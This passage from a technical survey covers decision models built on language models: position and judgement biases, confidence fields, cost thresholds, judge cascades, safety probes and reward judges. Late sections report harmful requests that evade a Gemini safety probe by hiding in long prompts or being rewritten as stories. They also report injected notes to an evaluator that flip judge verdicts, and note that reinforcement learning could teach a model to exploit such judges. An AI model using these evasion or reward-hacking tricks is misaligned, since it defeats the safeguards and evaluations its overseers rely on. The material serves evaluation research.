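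Separate yes/no questions avoid the shared total, but they did worse in eight of nine comparisons. A passage may look unhelpful on its own. For example, Jev gave the two tennis passages only 0.31 and 0.14 when asked whether each supported the answer.

Relevance cannot explain the whole imbalance, because identical options also received unequal shares. Munot sent the models lists of five copies of one correct option that differed only in position and a random identifier, so each copy should get 0.2. The gap between the highest and lowest shares was 17 to 26 points for Jev, 37 to 77 for d1 and 51 to 79 for OpenAI's model. d1 and OpenAI's model chose the first copy in 76% to 98% of their answers. On lists with one correct tool, however, moving it from first to tenth place changed Jev's and d1's accuracy by at most four points. Position seems to matter most when the content gives no reason to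 prefer one option. The request format makes the shares sum to 1, but their unevenness comes from the models. Since all three models are closed, the experiments cannot separate the backbone's effect from the head's.

### Judgement biases

In a well-known psychology experiment, people judge it more likely that a person has a certain job and belongs to an activist group than that the person has the job. This breaks a rule of probability, since everyone who has the job and belongs to the group also has the job. Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, gave Jev the original question 500 times, and it chose the right answer every time. On an adapted version, it chose the wrong answer all 500 times, with an average probability of about 0.97. Jev broke the rule in 54% of 15,000 responses across 30 such tasks.

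Jev may have learned the answer to the famous version from its training text, in which case its failure on the new version would come from the backbone or its training. The experiment does not test this. Option order did not cause the error in the first adapted version, because the answer was still wrong when the options were reversed. Across the 30 tasks, however, accuracy varied greatly with both wording and order.

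Other biases mostly changed the probabilities and left the chosen answer alone:

- **Framing.** Describing outcomes as losses instead of gains raised the average probability of a risky option by 34 points in the original task and lowered it by 11 in an adapted one. Jev chose the risky option in only 15 of 2,000 responses.
- **Sunk costs.** Jev always refused to invest more in a bad project. Mentioning money already spent raised the probability of investing from 1% to 6–7% in the original task and from 0% to about 9% in the adapted one.
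- **Anchoring.** Jev read that two dice had been thrown before it judged a shoplifting sentence on a scale from three to nine months. The average sentence was 6.34 months after a throw of 2 and 6.81 after a throw of 12.

The order of the options had a larger effect in a choice between eliminating one risk and preventing more harm overall. Jev chose to prevent more harm in 99.6% of responses when that option came second, but in 65.6% when it came first.

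### Bundled questions and the confidence field

*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) audited five open decision models with 0.8 to 27 billion weights. One test compared the answers to a yes/no question sent alone and sent with a choice question. Bundling changed 11.7% to 22.4% of the yes/no answers from Tev1-0.8B, but only 0.1% to 0.2% of those from Tev1-4B. Questions in the same request can interfere with each other unless an attention mask isolates them, and the strength of the interference depends on the model's size and training. In Li and colleagues' tests, bundling ten questions changed Jev's answers no more than repeating a request did.

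Delaunay also found that the separate "confidence" field is only a formula applied to the probabilities. The models below 10 billion weights use the entropy formula that fits TypeSafe's quick-start example. Imperatrice and colleagues define confidence differently for Jev's choice questions, as the rescaled top probability, and their measurements match this definition. Neither formula adds information about whether the answer is right. Jev's confidence was about 0.95 on the adapted job question, which it always got wrong.

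To explain individual decisions, Delaunay removed up to 512 combinations of words from a text and measured how the output changed. Measuring the change in probability can miss important words when the probability is close to 1, because even a large change in the logit barely moves it. If either of two words is enough to make a ticket urgent, removing one may lower the probability only from 0.999 to 0.99, while the logit falls from 6.9 to 4.6. In tests with planted either-or rules, using logits recovered the interaction between the words in 89.3% to 100% of cases, compared with 57.1% to 82.1% for probabilities.

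### Confidence without evidence

A model with no relevant information should spread its probability across the options or fall back on known base rates. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) cites an audit by Shankaranarayana, Runje and Jannink, which found that Jev's confidence can stay high when the state contains nothing relevant to the answer. Jev's overconfident answers about randomly drawn tickets are a related failure, though in that case the state contained the exact odds.

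Demir tested how models respond when the evidence is present but the correct decision is missing from the options. The models had to identify what a court had decided in a cited case. In 1,670 of 5,314 questions, Demir replaced the correct decision with a similar one from another case, so that "none of these" became the right answer. Jev still picked a decision in 30.1% of these questions, compared with 41.0% to 60.8% for the other three decision models and 37.8% to 85.6% for six generative models. But Jev also wrongly chose "none of these" in 26.2% of the questions where the correct decision was available.

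Munot's lists with no correct option gave a similar result. Jev and d1 answered all of them, with an average top probability between 0.49 and 0.87, although the format allowed an even spread of 0.1 over ten options. A "none of these" option lets the model reject the other answers, but Demir's results show that models often fail to choose it.

### Adding, comparing and thresholding

These failures do the most harm when a program calculates with the probabilities. Adding probabilities from separate yes/no questions is unsafe. In Li and colleagues' test, P(Y) + P(Z) exceeded Jev's P(Y or Z) by 0.137 on average. Comparing a yes/no probability of 0.60 with a choice probability of 0.55 is also unreliable, because the two forms differ by 0.09 on average even for the same label. A threshold fitted to one form may not suit the other, as TypeSafe's documentation also warns. If the labels are mutually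 exclusive, a single choice question at least guarantees that their probabilities sum to 1.

Taking the top answer is safer because small shifts in probability rarely change it. Jev and the eight other systems in Geuter and colleagues' breakdown answered all 160 negation questions correctly. But the top answer can still change, as the reordered exam questions and the adapted job question show. It is most reliable when one option is clearly better than the rest.

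## Acting on the probabilities

A support desk that gets a probability for each ticket still has to choose which tickets its software handles alone. The choice depends on how serious a mistake would be and on who can take over the uncertain tickets.

### The threshold rule

Let a right action gain $b$, let a wrong one cost $c$, and let handing the ticket over be worth nothing. If the answer is right with probability $p$, acting is worth $pb - (1-p)c$ on average. This is positive when

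$$p > \frac{c}{b+c}.$$

If correctly closing a ticket automatically saves 1 dollar of staff time and wrongly closing one costs 19 dollars, the program should close a ticket only when the probability that closing it is correct is above 19/20 = 0.95.

Handing over a ticket usually has some value. If a reviewer always gets the ticket right but costs $h$, handing it over is worth $b - h$, and the threshold becomes $1 - h/(b+c)$. With the same gain and loss, the threshold is again 0.95 if a review costs 1 dollar, and it rises to 0.99 if a review costs 20 cents.

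The rule assumes that the probabilities are calibrated. When the true probability is 0.95, a thousand actions earn 950 dollars on the right answers and lose 950 on the fifty wrong ones, so the program breaks even. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, checked the answers that their decision model scored above 0.9. On exam questions from MMLU-Pro, 94% of them were right, but on programming tasks only 74% were. A program that acted on a thousand of those programming answers would gain 740 dollars and lose 4,940. With these stakes, every percentage point of overconfidence costs 200 dollars per thousand actions. Underconfidence loses less money and is harder to notice. If answers scored 0.90 are right 97% of the time, each one sent to review forgoes 40 cents on average.

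Serving software can also cause wrong decisions by changing a probability before it is compared with the threshold. The code that Geuter and colleagues released moves every P(yes) between 0.2 and 0.8 to the nearer of 0.199 and 0.801. If a mistake does three times as much harm as a right action does good, the program should act only when P(yes) is above 0.75. For a ticket with a P(yes) of 0.55, the code returns 0.801, so the program acts when it should have handed the ticket over.

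### How much work a score can automate

A team that cannot quantify the harm from its mistakes may instead set an accuracy target and ask what share of answers it can accept automatically while keeping the accepted ones at that accuracy. The table shows the share Alves and Vermeersch measured for their correctness head on the frozen Gemma 2 model and for several other scores.

| Score | ECE | 90% target | 95% target | 97% target |
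|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head on hidden states | 0.22 | 85.5% | 62.1% | 38.2% |
| Random forest on the text alone | 0.30 | 73.1% | 22.7% | 4.6% |
| Average token log-probability | 0.11 | 71.8% | 15.4% | 8.4% |
| Laya, an open decision model | 0.07 | 57.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Gemma judging its own answer | 0.07 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Stated confidence | 0.07 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Using the three scores with the lowest calibration error, almost nothing could be automated at 95%, because some wrong answers still scored among the highest. Stated confidence also left few places to put a threshold, as it took only eight distinct values over 10,705 answers. The head's poor calibration did no harm here because the threshold was set from labelled answers, and only the ranking mattered.

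At the 95% target, wrong answers that passed the head's gate made up about 3% of all answers. Of the answers left for reviewers, 43% were wrong, compared with 19% overall, so reviewers saw more than twice as many errors as they would expect in a random sample of the same size.

An accuracy target applies to the average of all the answers the gate accepts, whereas the cost rule applies to each answer separately. Loosening the head's target from 97% to 95% automates about another 24% of the workload, but the figures in the table imply that only about 92% of those added answers are right. If a right answer earns $1 and a wrong one loses $19, each added answer loses 64 cents on average. The gate then breaks even overall at 95%, while at 97% it earns 40 cents per automated answer. A team that knows its costs should use them to set the threshold instead of choosing an accuracy target.

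On six question sets from other sources, the head could automate only 20.7% of answers at the 95% target, even with a threshold chosen on those same answers. No other score could automate more than 0.4%. Part of the drop came from the backbone, which answered 65% of the new questions correctly, compared with 81% of the original ones. These results all come from one small model, and nearly all the original questions had their answer in a supplied passage.

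### Jev as a judge

A program can also pass its uncertain answers to a stronger model instead of a person. Engineers call this escalation, and they call a series of models ordered from cheap to expensive a cascade. Cascades work well for grading language-model output, where a company may need thousands of verdicts on every new version of a model.

*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compared Jev with sixteen other judges. The reference judge, GPT-6 Astra, was the most expensive, at about $12 per 1,000 judgments. Jev cost 4.4 cents per 1,000, or 0.36% as much, and had a median time of 0.15 seconds, compared with 1.89 for GPT-6 Astra.

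| Task | Jev (%) | GPT-6 Astra (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two replies is better (RewardBench) | 92.5 | 92.5 |
| Is an answer supported by the evidence (HaluEval) | 87.3 | 88.4 |
| Does a final answer match the reference | 94.0 | 96.7 |
| Which of two difficult answers is correct (JudgeBench) | 78.6 | 93.1 |
| Pairs whose wrong answer is more elaborate (RM-Bench) | 76.6 | 90.1 |

A member of the team then judged the disputed items without seeing the labels or the judges' verdicts. This widened Jev's deficit to 3.0 points on a RewardBench sample and 2.5 points on a HaluEval sample. On JudgeBench, the reviewer agreed with GPT-6 on 57 of 69 disputed items and with Jev on one.

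Jev is about as accurate as GPT-6 when the verdict can be read off the text, but less accurate when the verdict has to be worked out. Both judges got 99% to 100% of RewardBench's code-repair pairs right, where the bug is visible. On LiveCodeBench problems, where the judge has to trace what a program does, Jev scored 21 points lower than GPT-6. On logic puzzles, Jev scored 68.4% and GPT-6 scored 95.9%.

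A comparison of models of equal size suggests that the cause is a lack of reasoning. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) tested 14 decision models as judges, including Kev-4B, which reached 68.3% on JudgeBench with a checklist of yes/no questions. Kev-4B's backbone, Qwen3.5-4B, reached 84.0% when it could reason first, but took a median of 117 seconds per verdict instead of 0.7.

Subramanian also avoided most of the reasoning by having GPT-5.6 write one short reference answer per prompt. The decision model then checks whether each response agrees with that answer, instead of working out the answer itself. With this method, 11 of the 14 models scored between 90.3% and 93.4% on JudgeBench, close to the 94.7% that Claude Opus 5.5 scored with reasoning. Choosing the best of 16 responses this way cost half a cent per prompt with Jev, compared with about eight cents for GPT-5.6 with reasoning.

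### What a cascade saves

A cascade works if the cheap judge's confidence is low when it is wrong. Li and colleagues used Jev's highest probability as its confidence. For pairs of answers, they averaged over both orders. When Jev's confidence was at least 0.9, it scored 94.7% and GPT-6 scored 94.4%. Below 0.9, Jev scored 67.7% and GPT-6 scored 75.0%.

They fixed a threshold of 0.9 using 96 labelled pairs and tested it on 1,610 others. The cascade sent 31.5% of the pairs to GPT-6 and reached 93.4% accuracy, slightly above GPT-6 alone (92.5%), for 41% of the fee. It could beat GPT-6 because the two judges made different mistakes. But most of these pairs came from RewardBench, the easier benchmark. On the JudgeBench pairs, the cascade scored 92.2% against GPT-6's 93.0%, but it escalated 65% of them and saved only a third of the fee.

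Choosing the threshold from so few labels is risky. The same procedure with GPT-5.6 as the stronger judge picked 0.7, which lost 4.8 points on JudgeBench. Only 32 of the 96 pairs used for the choice had come from there. Li and colleagues therefore recommend a stricter test. For each labelled item, let $d_i$ be 1 if only the cascade is right, −1 if only the stronger judge is right, and 0 otherwise. A threshold passes if

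$$\bar d - 1.645\,\frac{s_d}{\sqrt n} \ge -0.02,$$

where $\bar d$ is the average of the $d_i$, $s_d$ their standard deviation and $n$ the number of labels. The program uses the lowest threshold that passes, and escalates everything if none does. With about 100 labels for each kind of work, this cut the risk of losing more than two points from about 45% to under 1%.

This caution reduces the savings. In a live test on 570 pairs from two new and difficult sources, the cascade exactly matched GPT-6's accuracy of 90.2%, but it escalated 74% of the pairs, so it saved only a quarter of the fee.

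No threshold can correct a mistake that both judges make. GPT-6 repeated 15 of Jev's 75 errors on JudgeBench, and cheaper judges share more of Jev's errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) paired Jev with three inexpensive language models and found that they repeated nearly all of its most confident errors, so a cascade saved money but hardly beat the best single judge. Escalation also fails when the cheap judge gives its wrong verdicts high confidence. On long free-form responses with no reference to check against, Jev agreed with human labels 53.5% of the time at an average confidence of 0.91, and its confidence did not separate right verdicts from wrong ones at all.

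### Reasoning only when unsure

The stronger model can be the decision model's own backbone, given time to reason. In the system that Geuter and colleagues built on Gemma 4 31B, this happens when the top probability of the first pass falls below a threshold set for that type of question:

1. The program switches off the LoRA adapters, and the original model writes at most 512 tokens of reasoning.
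2. The decision model, with its adapters on again, reads the question together with this reasoning and returns new probabilities.
3. The program averages the logarithms of the old and new probabilities and applies a separately fitted temperature.

Reasoning on 16.5% of the questions raised the combined score for accuracy and calibration from 89.0 to 92.5. Reasoning on half of them raised it only to 94.1 and increased the mean time per decision from 58 milliseconds without reasoning to about two seconds.

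Chen and colleagues use the gap between the two highest log-probabilities to decide when the untuned backbone should reason about a question and replace the first answer with its own. They set the threshold so that 30% of their validation questions would go to reasoning. On their development sets, this recovered a median of 92% of the accuracy that full reasoning would have added, while using 27% to 58% of the tokens.

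Both triggers treat all uncertainty alike. If a ticket really has a 60% chance of needing a person, a low top probability is correct and more reasoning can't improve it. Geuter and colleagues acknowledge this weakness of a fixed threshold.

### Heads that flag harmful requests

A head trained on a chat model's own hidden states can replace a separate safety model. On ToxicChat, the best head that Meyoyan and Del Corro trained on their frozen Llama had an F1 of 84.5, compared with 82.2 for a separate classifier made for that dataset. On WildGuardMix, which mixes direct requests with disguised ones, the head scored 88.6, and WildGuard, a separate safety model with 7 billion weights, scored 88.9. The head was less accurate on a dataset it wasn't trained on. After training on WildGuardMix, it scored 72.9 on ToxicChat, though WildGuard scored only 70.8 there.

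Google DeepMind has put heads of this kind into use on Gemini. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe the research behind them, which concerns requests for help with cyberattacks. To choose a threshold, they minimise

$$50 \times \text{false-alarm rate} + 5 \times \text{miss rate}$$

on validation data. The weights do not mean that one false alarm is ten times as bad as one missed attack, because ordinary requests vastly outnumber attacks. If one request in 10,000 is an attack, they imply that a missed attack costs about a thousand times as much as a false alarm.

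Long prompts caused the most trouble. The team trained on short prompts because training on long ones cost 22 times as much, but users can send Gemini up to a million tokens. A linear head that averages over all tokens missed 99% of attacks hidden in long prompts, because a few harmful lines hardly change the average. Using the highest token score instead catches these attacks, but any one token in a long harmless prompt can then trigger a false alarm, and one such design flagged 82% of harmless long prompts. The team selected a design that takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest. It missed 3% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of the harmless long prompts.

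Overall, this head had a weighted error of 2.6%, compared with 2.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to do the same job, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. A cascade with two thresholds did better than either, although the error bars are wide. It used the head's decision when the score was very low or very high and sent the 8% in between to Flash. Neither the head nor Flash is safe against a determined attacker. When another Gemini model rewrote attacks as innocent-looking stories, the head missed 42% of them and Flash missed 21%.

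### A decision model as a reward

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every answer the model tries. In mathematics, a program can compare the answer with a key, but many tasks have no key. Agnihotri and Kapoor tested whether a decision model could replace the key. Their judge has a trained readout head on a Qwen3.8-27B backbone, and all its weights stay fixed while the other model is trained. Given a problem and a solution, the judge returns the probability that the final answer is correct. They average this probability over both orders of the options and apply Platt scaling fitted on 1,024 labelled answers from other models.

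The model in training, Qwen3-1.7B, writes eight solutions to each problem. Training makes a solution more likely if its reward is above the average of the eight and less likely if it is below. When two of the eight are right and an answer key sets the rewards, each right solution has an advantage (its reward minus the average) of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. If a judge instead gives right solutions 0.73 and wrong ones 0.41, the advantage of each right solution is only 0.24, so the model learns more slowly.

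| Reward | Accuracy on 500 held-out problems (%) |
|---|---|
| No training | 72.2 |
| Random | 72.8 |
| Option letters of the same backbone | 75.5 |
| Decision model | 76.8 |
| Answer key | 76.9 |

The decision model did as well as the key without access to any reference answer. Its lead over the letter readout was within the noise of a single run.

The model in training can learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses instead of solving the problem, because the judge is fixed and reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earns a high score. Agnihotri and Kapoor looked for this by checking every training answer against the key. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true accuracy throughout, so they saw no sign of such exploitation. But the training lasted only 100 steps, with a small model and one kind of task.

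Decision models have weaknesses that a model could learn to exploit during such training. When Subramanian added a note addressed to the evaluator to the worse of two answers, it reversed none of DReX-Max's correct verdicts, but 23% of Jev's and 49% of Mercury-Decide's. A model rewarded by Mercury-Decide would earn more reward by learning to write such notes. Text that only looks careful could also raise the reward, since elaborate wrong answers often misled Jev.

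The judge's calibration can also fail when the problems change. When Agnihotri and Kapoor trained only on problems that the small model mostly got wrong, the average reward was 0.28 but the true accuracy was 0.17. Training with the judge's reward still helped, but less than training with the answer key. They suggest recalibrating on about a hundred labelled answers to hard problems. Checking the reward against labelled answers throughout training would also show whether it had begun to rise without the accuracy. Calibration is even harder to maintain when a head reads the hidden states of the model being trained, because training can change those states as well as the text.

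### When good single decisions do not add up

An agent makes many decisions in a row, and a wrong one can spoil those that follow. Duan and colleagues tested Jev in τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. They compared an ordinary agent, in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash chooses each action and fills in its details, with a version in which Jev chooses the action and DeepSeek-V4-Flash writes the rest.

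| | Ordinary agent | Jev choosing actions |
|---|---|---|
| Success, shop | 86.1% | 73.9% |
| Success, airline | 58.0% | 48.0% |
| Success, overall | 77.6% | 66.1% |
| Median time per episode | 267 s | 161 s |
| Time exceeded by the slowest 5% | 696 s | 816 s |

Typical episodes became faster, but the slowest ones took longer because wrong choices led to repeated lookups and attempts to recover. Some failures began with the language model, which filled in the wrong details after Jev had chosen the action.

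A small difference in the risk of a fatal mistake per turn is enough to produce this drop. An episode took about 13.4 turns in both versions. If every turn carried the same independent risk, success rates of 77.6% and 66.1% would correspond to risks of 1.9% and 3.0% per turn. A benchmark of single decisions would need thousands of questions to reliably detect a difference of one percentage point.

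If each of thirteen actions is right 95% of the time, all thirteen succeed in only 51% of episodes. Raising that to 90% requires each action to be right 99.2% of the time. The cost $c$ of a wrong step in such a chain has to include the loss of the rest of the episode, so the threshold for acting is much higher than for a single ticket.
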